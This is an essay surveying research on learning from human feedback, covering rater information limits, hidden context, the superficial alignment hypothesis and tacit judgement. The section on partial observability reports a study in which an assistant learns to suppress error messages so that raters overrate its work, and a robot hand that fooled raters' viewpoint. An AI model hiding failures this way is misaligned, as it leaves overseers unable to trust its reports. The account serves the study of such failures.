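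The post *bits per sample* on Patel's site points out that how much a model learns per unit of computation depends on how many samples it gets and how many bits each sample carries. For human feedback, the raters' time often limits learning more than computation does. WebGPT used about 20,000 comparisons, which at ten minutes each took over 3,000 hours. If its raters were as consistent as InstructGPT's, they supplied about two bits an hour.

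In the later stages of RLHF, a reward model can score hundreds of thousands of new answers, but all its information about the raters comes from their original comparisons. Developers usually build the reward model from a language model, and the knowledge it inherits lets it apply the raters' preferences to questions that no rater has judged.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes how people often conclude from such estimates that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviour already in the base model. The writer finds it puzzling that the method succeeds with so little information. The estimates rule out teaching a large body of facts through comparisons. They are much weaker evidence against teaching judgement this way, because a few bits can make a big difference to how a model uses what it knows.

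### Hidden context

The amount of information matters less if the information is misleading. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, a lapse of attention, or the instructions the rater was following. It gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which slightly helps the majority and seriously harms the students who need it.

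Missing context can have the same effect when raters make different assumptions about a question. Suppose a user asks what dose of a painkiller is right for a fever but doesn't say who has the fever. Seventy percent of the raters assume it is an adult, and 30% assume it is a child. They compare three answers. The values in this table are invented for illustration.

| Answer | Value if an adult is ill | Value if a child is ill | Average value | Comparisons won |
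|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the adult dose | 10 | −100 | −23 | 70% |
| Asks who is ill | 9 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Gives the child's dose | 0 | 10 | 3 | 30% |

Asking who is ill is the sensible response. It is almost as good as the best answer in either case, and it has by far the highest average value. But most raters are thinking of an adult, and they put the adult dose first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a standard reward model ranks answers by how often they beat the others on average, which voting theory calls the Borda count. The reward model therefore ranks the adult dose first, although that answer has the worst average value.

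Optimisation makes this worse. If raters compare only the two doses, the 70–30 split produces a reward gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of giving the adult dose by exp(0.85/0.02), which is more than a billion billion. The model would then recommend the adult dose to practically everyone who asked the question in those words, even though nearly a third of the raters would have given the child's dose.

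This happens because a comparison records which answer won but not by how much. A rater who thinks the adult dose could poison a child has no more influence than one who finds the follow-up question a minor nuisance. Casper and colleagues give an example with two kinds of answer. The first is always worth 1 to a rater. The second is worth 10, but the rater recognises its value only 40% of the time and otherwise scores it 0. The second kind averages 4 by the rater's own scores but loses 60% of the comparisons. An answer that points out a subtle flaw in a question could easily lose this way if most raters don't see the flaw.

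The raters' own common sense could still correct the result in the dose example. Suppose some raters notice that the question doesn't say who is ill, so they rank the clarifying question first and the adult dose last, while the rest still split 70–30. If more than a sixth of the raters do this, the clarifying question gets the highest reward. Hidden context is therefore most dangerous when nearly all the raters fill in the missing facts without noticing, and telling them to look for missing facts might prevent much of the harm.

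Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that comparisons sometimes work well despite hidden context. If the hidden context only adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every answer, the reward model will normally rank answers by their average value. But in some cases no method could recover that ranking from comparisons, even with unlimited data. Giving more weight to people with strong preferences is not always better either, and the researchers warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

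To look for hidden context in real data, the researchers used a set of comparisons that Anthropic had published. In half of them, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both halves has no information about which instruction the rater was following. The researchers tested this model on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer.

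A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons preferred the harmful answer for 52% of these prompts. One trained only on the harmlessness comparisons preferred it for 4%, but was no better than chance at predicting which answers to ordinary questions raters found more helpful. The model trained on both preferred the harmful answer for 25%. Raters judging harm had expressed a clear view, but combining their choices with the helpfulness comparisons weakened its effect.

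The researchers then had the reward model produce a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. On a scale where 1 means that the text of the answers accounts for all the variation in scores, one version of this model reached 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The drop shows that context can have a detectable effect on the data even when nobody has recorded it. When another version judged each answer by the bottom of its range, it preferred the harmful answer for 13% of the jailbreaks, with little loss of accuracy in predicting helpfulness. The researchers tested only reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them, so it is unknown how much this would improve a chatbot's answers.

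### When raters see only part of what happened

In the dose example, raters base their choices on an assumption that the reward model can't detect. A model may also have information that the raters lack. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software while a rater reads a log of its work. If an installation fails, the log normally contains an error message, but the assistant can add a command that hides such messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace. When the log doesn't mention the software, the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it. If the rater thinks a hidden error is unlikely enough, RLHF rewards the assistant for hiding errors.

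The researchers assume that a rater forms beliefs about what happened from what is visible, and tends to choose whatever is better on average given those beliefs. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model then learns how good the work looks to the rater. The researchers prove that if the best-looking behaviour is not the best behaviour, and the same events always look the same to the rater, the trained model must have at least one of two faults.

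One of these is "deceptive inflation", in which the model leads the rater to overestimate its work more than the best possible model would, and gets a higher reward as a result. The other is "overjustification", in which the model puts too much effort into proving that it did well. The paper compares this to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser going over the past week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. In one example, raters who distrust a short log teach the assistant to produce a long one that they would rather not read.

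Developers who knew exactly what raters saw and believed could try to correct for it, and sometimes this would be enough. But in the example with hidden errors, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. Developers can't learn from the raters' choices how much they would object to this, because the raters never knowingly choose between an assistant that switches off error messages and one that doesn't. Lang and colleagues prove that in such cases even unlimited comparisons leave the raters' true preferences uncertain.

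The same limit applies to bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, meaning claims made without concern for whether they are true. A rater who sees only the finished text can't reward a model for checking a claim that would have looked right without the check. WebGPT's citations helped by showing raters some of the evidence.

The proofs concern an idealised rater, and the experiments used simulated raters on two small installation tasks. In four cases where standard RLHF failed to find the best behaviour, a version that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. Using this version with real raters would require knowing how likely they thought every possible sequence of events was, which is impractical.

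The basic problem also occurs in practice. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that researchers trained to grasp an object, using feedback from raters who watched it on a flat screen. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object instead of towards the object, because the two looked the same on the screen.

### Why a few bits could be enough

If a model already knows what people know about the world and can already apply many different standards to an answer, raters' choices only have to indicate which standard to use. A few kilobytes of choices could be enough for that, though far too little to contain the knowledge itself. Suppose the model represents a million possible standards. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ possibilities, slightly more than a million, so 20 bits are enough to pick one. At 0.36 bits each, that takes about 55 comparisons,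 provided each one rules out as many standards as possible.

Real comparisons would be much less efficient than this, but there is a lot of room for waste. If only one in a hundred of the 100,000 comparisons involved a false premise, those thousand would still carry about 360 bits. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* recounts that researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 bits of human feedback. They found it more elegant than the backflip produced by a reward function they had spent two hours writing by hand. The raters only had to recognise a better attempt, because the robot could work out how to jump by trial and error.

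The reply assumes that the model already represents the right standard, which a calculation of bits can't establish. It also assumes that training will find this standard and not a cruder one that fits the choices equally well. Suppose a model could learn either to object to nonsense or to object to unfamiliar words. If both rules favour the same answer in every training comparison, even 100,000 comparisons can't distinguish between them. To separate the rules, raters would need to see sensible questions full of rare words and absurd questions that use only common ones. InstructGPT's training data contained few false premises of any kind.

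Finally, the reply assumes that raters' mistakes mostly cancel out. Suppose raters make a thousand comparisons, each between a right answer and one that only sounds right. If they pick the right answer 84% of the time, about 840 choices will favour it, and the reward model can easily learn the correct standard. But if the wrong answer convinces them 60% of the time, about 600 choices will favour it, and collecting ten times as many comparisons would only give the reward model stronger evidence for the wrong standard.

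## Whether feedback teaches judgement or brings out what the model already has

A few hundred bits of feedback can be enough only if the model already has the standard of judgement that the feedback reflects. There is a good case that it does, because people have written down their reactions to bad advice, false claims and silly questions in reviews, forum replies, textbooks and jokes. A base model that predicts such text well must to some extent predict what people find absurd. It also predicts what a parodist or a crank would write, so on this view feedback only has to make it answer as a sensible person would.

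The formula for the ideal result of optimisation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that, after the demonstrations, a model objects to the sock question once in a thousand attempts, and that objecting earns 0.2 more reward than its other answers. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of objecting by exp(0.2/0.02), or about 22,000, so the model objects about 96% of the time. It would seem to have learned that the question is silly, although it could already write the objection before the feedback.

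Real training could easily miss such a rare answer. The last stage of InstructGPT's training sampled about eight answers per prompt, so an answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance would turn up on fewer than 1% of prompts. This is a good reason to start with demonstrations like those Schulman proposed, which make objections common enough for the later training to reward.

### What base models know about their own answers

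Schulman's proposal depends on models being able to estimate whether they know something. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested this on Anthropic's base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. They measured calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred answers a 70% chance of being right, about seventy will be right. The largest model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in many subjects, as long as it could see the lettered options before choosing.

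The team then had the model answer questions in its own words and asked it whether each answer was true. The answers it rated as more likely true than false were right much more often than its answers overall. Without worked examples, though, its estimates were poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%.

In a third experiment, they trained the model to estimate, before it answered a question, how likely it was to be right. They measured how often a question the model could answer received a higher estimate than one it couldn't, so guessing would score 50%. After training on trivia questions alone, the model scored 86% on new trivia, 93% on arithmetic, 69% on writing short programs and 61% on completing stories. Its ability to predict its own success therefore carried over to new kinds of task, but unevenly, and its estimates on them were usually too low.

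These models date from 2022, but they had received no human feedback, so feedback can't have taught them this. When the researchers replaced one of the options with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. That result is less encouraging for a BS detector, because rejecting a nonsense question is more like rejecting every option than choosing the best one. A base model may be good at comparing answers and still too rarely reject them all when none is good.

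### How little training it takes

If later training mostly brings out what a model already has, a small amount of it should have a large effect. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities as a base model, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. They trained a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, without any comparisons. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged its answers at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time, and at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time.

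The two companies' models were built on different base models, so comparing them doesn't isolate what RLHF adds. The results on harmful requests suggest that the 1,000 demonstrations, only 13 of which covered such requests, left something out. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. Recognising the purpose of an innocent-looking request takes common-sense judgement, which a good format doesn't provide.

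Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used a prompt instead of further training. They gave base models about 670 words of general instructions and three example answers in the style of a helpful assistant. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then scored the models' answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The largest Llama-2 base model averaged 3.33 with a plain prompt and 4.74 with the longer one, slightly above the 4.67 of Meta's RLHF version. The smallest averaged 4.33 with the longer prompt, below the 4.47 of its RLHF version. So a prompt can replace much of the later training if the base model is good enough, at least as measured by these scores.

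The prompt may not help with nonsensical questions, such as one about eating socks. Its examples begin by affirming the user's question, which is the wrong way to start a reply to a question that makes no sense.

Lin and colleagues also compared models token by token. They had a trained model write an answer and checked how the base model ranked each token at that point in the text. The trained model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the other tokens were matters of style or caution, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". The researchers took this as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

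The percentages may understate the change. At each point, the base model was given the trained model's answer so far. Once a reply begins "However, there is no evidence", even a base model will probably continue sensibly. Whether a model objects to a question or goes along with it may depend on one or two tokens near the beginning, so a change to 5% of the tokens could reverse the answer. This still fits the idea that training brings out an existing judgement, but a change in "style" can matter a great deal to the user.

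### Measuring what is already there

Later studies tried to measure how much of the improvement the base model was already capable of. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) trained only the final layer of two Llama-2 base models to imitate their RLHF versions. This layer turns a model's internal state into probabilities for the next token.

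| Model and test | Base model | New final layer only | RLHF version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, TruthfulQA | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| 13 billion parameters, TruthfulQA | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| 7 billion parameters, school maths | 4% | 14% | 23% |
| 13 billion parameters, school maths | 7% | 23% | 32% |

Across the two models, the new layer recovered 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA, the test of popular falsehoods, and 58% of the gain in maths. The models therefore already had much of what they needed to avoid those falsehoods before the later training. Chen and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to better reasoning and use of context. In one example, the model with the new layer set out the cost of some pastries in clear steps, as the RLHF version did, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

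Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that knowledge can be present in a model even if changing one layer doesn't bring it out. They measure instead the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given score. In symbols, if θ is the model, T the task and δ the target score, the quantity is

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

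The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of added parameters. If it is short, most of what the task requires must already be in the model. Nobody can compute the exact minimum length, so the researchers searched for the shortest programs they could find. One program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the base version of Olmo3, a 32-billion-parameter model, to 72.2% on school maths problems. Without such a program, none of the base models they tested scored above 29.6%.

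About 12,000 comparisons would carry the same amount of information at InstructGPT's level of agreement. But the researchers counted only the length of the finished program, not the effort of finding it. They could search for the most useful few hundred bytes, whereas the information in raters' choices depends on which prompts and answers they happen to see. Even if a few hundred bytes are enough to improve a model's answers, RLHF may not find that improvement. The tests also covered maths, translation and following instructions, so we don't know how long a program would have to be to make a base model object to nonsense.

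The same study also contains evidence that later training does more than bring out what a model already has. The best maths score the researchers could get from the base version of SmolLM3, a smaller model, was 58.4%, compared with 82.8% after its developers' full training. The later training included practice material for this test, which partly explains the rise, and a better method might have got more out of the base model. But *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found a similar pattern. When models trained on maths and multi-step reasoning, their style stopped improving after about 100 examples, but their reasoning kept improving with more, so they seem to need real practice to get better at difficult reasoning.

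### What changes inside the model

Researchers can also look for judgement in a model's internal state rather than in what it writes. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions that had gone through post-training, which is all the training that follows the base model, including demonstrations and feedback. They used simple true and false statements, such as claims that a city is in a particular country. They subtracted a model's average internal state for the false statements from its average for the true ones, which gave them a direction along which the two kinds of statement separate.

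Researchers found a direction in the base version of Llama 3.1 that separates true statements from false ones, and it also worked in the post-trained version. There it classified 81% to 99% of statements correctly, depending on the subject, always within four percentage points of what the post-trained version's own direction achieved. Post-training had largely preserved the model's distinction between true and false.

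Refusal of harmful requests gave a different result. When the researchers pushed the post-trained model's internal state along its own refusal direction, it refused every harmless request they tried, but it refused only 8% when they used the base model's refusal direction. Post-training had changed how the model represents refusal much more than how it represents truth, which is roughly what one would expect if training changes how a model responds to falsehood but not how it recognises it.

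However, refusing to help with explosives is different from telling a user that a question is meaningless, and a statement that puts a city in the wrong country is false but still makes sense. Some recognition also improved, with classification of statements about cities rising from 81% in the base model to 95% after post-training. The training may therefore have made some existing distinctions clearer.

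If a model already represents what is true, developers might reward it for agreeing with that representation instead of relying on raters. Macijauskas (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models*, built such a reward model from a language model's internal signals. Training with it made the chatbot Vicuna more accurate on a chosen set of questions with two possible answers, though the method failed with the older GPT-2 XL. Such a reward could stop a model from saying things it represents as false, but it couldn't correct errors in the representation itself.

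### Whether feedback makes models judge more like people

If feedback passes on raters' judgement, trained models should respond more like people. *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024) compared three versions of GPT-3: the original, one trained to follow instructions, and one trained with RLHF. It tested them on grammar, the acceptability of sentences, and knowledge of events. The RLHF version's answers were significantly closer to people's. It made more of the mistakes people make, and it tended to be uncertain where people disagreed.

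*Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference* (2023) offers similar evidence. The researchers gave models short stories in which an event either happened or explicitly didn't, then measured the models' surprise at a later event that depended on it. For instance, a baked cake should be surprising if nobody put it in the oven. The RLHF-trained version of GPT-3.5 detected such contradictions more consistently than the other GPT models, but it also differed from them in other ways, so RLHF may not be the cause.

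A much larger study of newer models reached the opposite conclusion about human-likeness. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected almost 26 million responses by 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured the probability each model gave to what people did. Post-trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Olmo models nearly always predicted people worse than their base models did. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, both below the 0.2 conventionally considered small.

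The gap has grown with time. Among Alibaba's Qwen models trained to follow instructions, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. This may explain part of the disagreement with Contreras Kallens and colleagues, who tested much older models. The choice of tasks probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because the gap was among the largest in experiments on language, which they also studied.

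Both studies measured how closely models match people, including their mistakes. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's biases and mental shortcuts, which training for correct answers then overwrites. If so, training that makes a model more accurate can also make it less human-like. Most of the participants in Pennycook's experiments found invented sentences at least somewhat profound, so a model that recognised the sentences as meaningless would predict their ratings badly. Still, the result counts against the simple view that later training only selects the ordinary human response from those the base model has learned.

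### What later training can damage

Bringing out one ability can suppress another. In a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF appeared very badly calibrated. RLHF concentrates probability on the outputs that earn the most reward, so the models gave some answers far more probability than their accuracy justified.

Most of the damage was reversible. The researchers adjusted the "temperature", a setting that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. A temperature of 2.5 raises each probability to the power of 1/2.5 and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives one answer 99% and the only alternative 1%, this reduces the 99% to about 86%. The same temperature largely corrected the models' confidence on three different tests, so RLHF had exaggerated that confidence without destroying the information behind it.

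But chatbot users see words rather than probabilities, and this correction doesn't make a model express doubt in words. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that this kind of correction couldn't fix, and developers have since used reinforcement learning much more heavily.

Overconfidence after training also occurs in models from developers other than Anthropic. Du and colleagues write that post-trained models differ in confidence from base models, citing OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, and that post-trained models tend to be overconfident, citing other research from that year. They looked for the cause in a small group of neurons that help regulate confidence, but these neurons were nearly the same before and after post-training, and the cause remains unclear.

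Training can also make a model worse at using what it knows. Lin and colleagues used their prompt to ask a base model whether Facebook had changed its name, and it correctly said the company was now called Meta. The version trained on demonstrations denied that the name had changed. They also cite an experiment in which training on one set of demonstrations reduced a model's score on a broad knowledge test from 42.5 to 30.3. These failures came from training on demonstrations, so they are evidence against careless training in general more than against RLHF.

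### The dispute over everyday good sense

By the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, chatbots trained with RLHF usually did what users meant. One participant in an online debate argued that this should change people's minds about how hard it is to give an AI system human judgement. He said it had seemed plausible in 2019 that developers would need much more elaborate methods to make a model follow the intention behind a request instead of its literal wording, avoid harmful side effects, and handle unexpected moral dilemmas reasonably. In his view, simple RLHF with a careful supervisor had proved adequate for all three.

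He accepted that RLHF would fail at some point, but thought it mattered a great deal how capable systems were when it did. If it still works for systems as capable as people, those systems could help to supervise their successors.

His main opponent replied that if someone had told him in 2019 how OpenAI would train GPT-4, he would have predicted roughly how it behaves, so its good behaviour gave him little reason to change his mind. He expected trouble from systems that pursue goals over long periods and understand their own situation well, including that people are training them. Such a system wouldn't fail by taking requests too literally, because it would know what people meant, but it might still not do it.

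The two were partly arguing about different things. The first had good evidence that feedback can get a model to apply ordinary good sense to ordinary requests, which is most of what an everyday BS detector would need to do. He had less evidence about side effects, because GPT-4 was mainly a chatbot and a system that only writes text has few chances to cause them. His opponent claimed to have expected the result, which is hard to check. When pressed to predict when RLHF would fail, the opponent named a type of system but no date. But he was right that success on familiar requests is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. If training selects a pattern that the base model learned from human writing, it should work best where people have written a lot about similar cases.

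### Which judgements selection can explain

Feedback can bring out a judgement that doesn't appear in the training text. A model can reject the sock question by combining what it has read about socks, eating and meditation. Selection is a good explanation for GPT-4's improvement at rating empty sentences after a few examples, for the gains on popular falsehoods, and for models learning to express doubts they already have.

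Selection can't supply facts the model never learned. A base model's training data doesn't cover later events, the habits of a particular firm, or whether the shop owner's new supplier is honest. Feedback can train the model to ask about such things, which is often the sensible response, but it can't supply the answers. Selection also doesn't explain improvements in reasoning that require practice on thousands of examples.

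Feedback also needs raters who can recognise the better answer. A base model's training data contains both common mistakes and experts' corrections, and raters who share a mistake will bring out that mistake in the model.

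## Whether choices can pass on judgement that people cannot put into words

A rater may recognise the better of two answers without being able to say what makes it better. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face without being able to say how, much as they recognise that the sock question is silly.

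Critics of human feedback think a comparison between two answers records too little to convey tacit knowledge. Supporters can reply that people can't write a judgement into a rule if they can't state it, but they can still use it when they choose between answers. If so, choices may be one of the few ways to get such judgement into a model.

### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what stops people from putting it into words.

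Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words if someone made the effort. It may go unsaid because they are keeping a secret or don't realise what the other person needs to be told. In the early 1970s, Collins studied scientists who were learning to build a new type of laser. He recalls in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that much of the knowledge they needed was relational, but they still had to get it through contact with people who already had it.

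Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, as the rules of a language do. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but Collins thinks it can't judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable, because that depends on the standards of the people who bake and eat bread.

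Collins thinks people could in principle make the relational and somatic kinds of tacit knowledge explicit, but he sees no way to do this for the collective kind. He doesn't claim this will always be so, since somebody may one day explain how social life works. Polanyi was less interested in such a classification and, as Henry notes in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, emphasised the process of knowing.

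Relational knowledge should be the easiest to give a model, because people can write it down when asked. Raters' choices can also convey it. For example, a rater may prefer the answer that warns a shop owner about paying in advance, even though nobody thought to mention such warnings in the instructions.

A rater who cycles can reject advice that would make a cyclist fall off, even if she can't explain how she balances. Choices between texts won't teach anyone to balance on a bicycle, but a chatbot only needs to avoid giving such advice.

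Collective knowledge matters most for a BS detector. Whether a question is silly, a metaphor makes sense or an impressive phrase is empty depends on a group's shared standards for using words. People's writing and choices both contain evidence of these standards, but only as they were at the time. The choices also have to come from people who share the standards.

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes a disagreement among philosophers and sociologists about how far language models can acquire such knowledge. Céline Budding argues that they can have tacit knowledge in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies. Roughly, this requires an internal state that represents a piece of knowledge and plays a causal role whenever the model uses it. Collins and Simon Thorne reply that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using collective knowledge that small groups of experts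 form in conversation, and that language models can't currently access this knowledge. They also argue that much of the models' apparent progress comes from people writing down more of what they say to each other, so the intelligence is still human.

Budding and Collins could both be right, because an internal state of the kind Davies describes could contain some knowledge without containing what a closed group of physicists knows. For someone who wants a model to object to nonsense, it doesn't much matter whose intelligence the objection comes from.

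### Learning from what others accept and reject

People often learn a group's standards by watching its decisions. A young researcher reads a conference's published criteria, but also notices which papers it accepts and which win prizes. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a very large study on this observation in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They also cite earlier research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having the inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules didn't.

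Suppose an editor likes stories in which the narrator holds something back but can't say how much is enough. "Hold something back" would be a poor rule, because it omits the part that takes judgement. The editor's last thousand acceptances and rejections contain evidence about how much is enough, and a model trained on them might learn the pattern. It might instead learn that the editor tends to accept shorter stories.

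Spangher and colleagues tested how much a model can learn from such decisions beyond the criteria people can write down. Their dataset contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements, arranged into 42 prediction tasks in mathematics, coding, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. Some judgements are decisions by gatekeepers, such as a conference accepting a paper. Others are selections by experts, such as prizes, or the combined votes of a community. Only 16 million of the judgements are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes. The rest come from totals, including about 219 million reactions to news outlets' tweets.

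For each task, the researchers built three kinds of predictor. The first uses only checks that a program can run, such as whether a change to some software makes a failing test pass. The second adds criteria written in ordinary language, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when read aloud. A language model scores each text on each criterion, and a smaller model learns how to combine the scores. The third, called the full model, is a language model with 8 billion parameters trained directly on the texts and people's choices. The researchers built one version that also received the scores from the written criteria and one that did not, and used whichever did better.

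They measured accuracy by the chance that a predictor scores a randomly picked successful text above a randomly picked unsuccessful one. Statisticians call this the AUC. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The share of the predictable preference that written criteria capture is

(AUC of the criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

For upvotes on stories in a Reddit writing community, the programs reached 0.609, the written criteria 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Measured from 0.5, the programs captured about 37% of the full model's gain and the written criteria about 57%. The researchers call the 43% that the criteria missed the articulability gap.

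A gap like this could just mean that the criteria were bad. To make them as good as possible, the researchers drew on 53,413 criteria published in rubrics, professional guides and community rules. They also had language models propose more after reading successful and unsuccessful texts, and then improved the wording of each criterion. To estimate what they had missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If most new proposals repeat criteria already on the list, few are left to find. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that adding more criteria would never raise it above 0.668.

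### How much the written criteria missed

The next table gives the average gap in each field over 19 of the tasks.

| Field | What people chose | Share missed by written criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Papers accepted, highlighted or widely cited | 39% |
| Creative writing | Stories that readers upvoted or followed | 39% |
| Humour | Jokes that readers upvoted or editors picked | 15% |
| Code | Software changes merged, answers accepted or upvoted | 14% |
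| Public comments on US regulations | Comments that agencies answered or acted on | 14% |
| Mathematics | Answers accepted, upvoted or rewarded | 12% |
| Press releases | Releases that news outlets picked up | 11% |

Written criteria captured between 61% and 89% of what the full model could predict. The result for humour surprised the researchers, who had expected jokes to be among the hardest things to explain. One of the best criteria was whether a joke misleads the listener and then reveals the trick.

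These criteria work only because a language model reads them. An ordinary program could not apply a phrase like "no stumbles read aloud", but a reader who already knows what good prose sounds like can. Spangher and colleagues accept that what counts as articulable depends on who is reading. Some of the tacit knowledge in these tasks is therefore already in the model that scores the texts, and the written criterion only has to point to it.

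The gaps were largest for community votes and smallest for selections by experts, perhaps because experts often have to defend their choices and so prefer criteria they can state. The gaps also tended to be larger in tasks where more people took part in each decision, with a correlation of 0.46. The researchers see this as consistent with Collins's idea of collective knowledge, although they acknowledge that the number of people mostly depends on whether a community, a gatekeeper or an expert was choosing.

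Two people read the texts that scored much higher under the full model than under the criteria. They noticed clear writing, twists and new ideas, but often found it hard to describe these qualities beyond naming them. Attempts to turn such observations into new criteria closed very little of the gap.

### What happens when written criteria do the choosing

In 16 of the tasks, people had picked from a group of texts, such as several answers to one question. In 13 of these tasks, the full model identified their choice more often than the written criteria did. When the two gave different predictions about which paper would be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria. For stories, it was right 1.5 times as often.

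The researchers also wanted to know what would be lost if developers trained models to satisfy written criteria. They had language models write 18 answers to each prompt, and for stories they added some written by people. Both predictors then ranked each group. On average, the full model's top-ranked answer came at about the 70th percentile of the criteria-based ranking, while the top answer in the criteria-based ranking came only at about the 60th percentile of the full model's.

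In one group of 22 stories about a necromancer, the criteria ranked a scene between a master and an apprentice highest. Half of the scene was dialogue, and it had full marks for rising tension and payoff but none for voice. The full model ranked a quiet first-person account highest, which had full marks for voice but none for rising tension or payoff. Each of these stories came about tenth in the other ranking.

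Spangher and colleagues conclude that stressing written criteria loses the preferences that the criteria leave out, while following the full model loses less of what the criteria contain. But no person judged the generated texts, so the test shows only that the two rankings differ, not which one people would prefer. The researchers also didn't train a language model against either predictor. Some of the asymmetry is expected, since the full model could learn from the criteria as well as other information, while the criteria-based predictor could use only the criteria.

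### How far this supports learning from raters' choices

Like the full model, a reward model in RLHF learns from choices, so these results favour it over a written rubric wherever the gap is real. The researchers don't claim that the gap is tacit knowledge. They ruled out several other explanations, which leaves preferences that their best criteria failed to capture. No expert in the fields wrote a rubric for the study, and a good expert rubric might have captured more.

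The gap could also come from features that predict success without making a text better, such as the time of posting or the use of fashionable terms. In 13 tasks, the researchers removed the influence of every such feature they had identified from the full model's scores. Its predictions stayed well above chance in 12 of them but remained better than the written criteria in only three. They consider this test deliberately harsh because it also removes real quality that coincides with such a feature, as when a longer story is also a better one. Even so, the large average for peer review looks less secure than it does in the table, because the suspect features predicted decisions to accept or reject a paper better than the written criteria did.

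Upvotes on stories and citations of papers are the best evidence for a real gap, because the gap remained for both after the researchers removed the suspect features. The full model still scored 0.737 on stories and 0.773 on citations, against 0.665 and 0.724 for the criteria. For citations, the researchers then supplemented the criteria with a measure of how well the most similar papers in the training data had done. This closed 46% of the gap without stating any new criterion. The full model had probably learned, in part, what the rest of the field looks like, which a newcomer also picks up by reading. But the same addition closed little of the gap for stories and none of it for upvotes on jokes.

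A more basic difficulty for RLHF is that nobody in this dataset was rating answers for pay. Conference reviewers belong to the field, and readers who follow a serial want the next chapter. InstructGPT's raters worked from written instructions, and OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers. Spangher and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people under observation tend to fall back on preferences they can state. They recommend learning from decisions that communities have already made, and advise against going back to collecting comparisons. If they are right, comparisons by hired raters may contain less unstated judgement than these results suggest.

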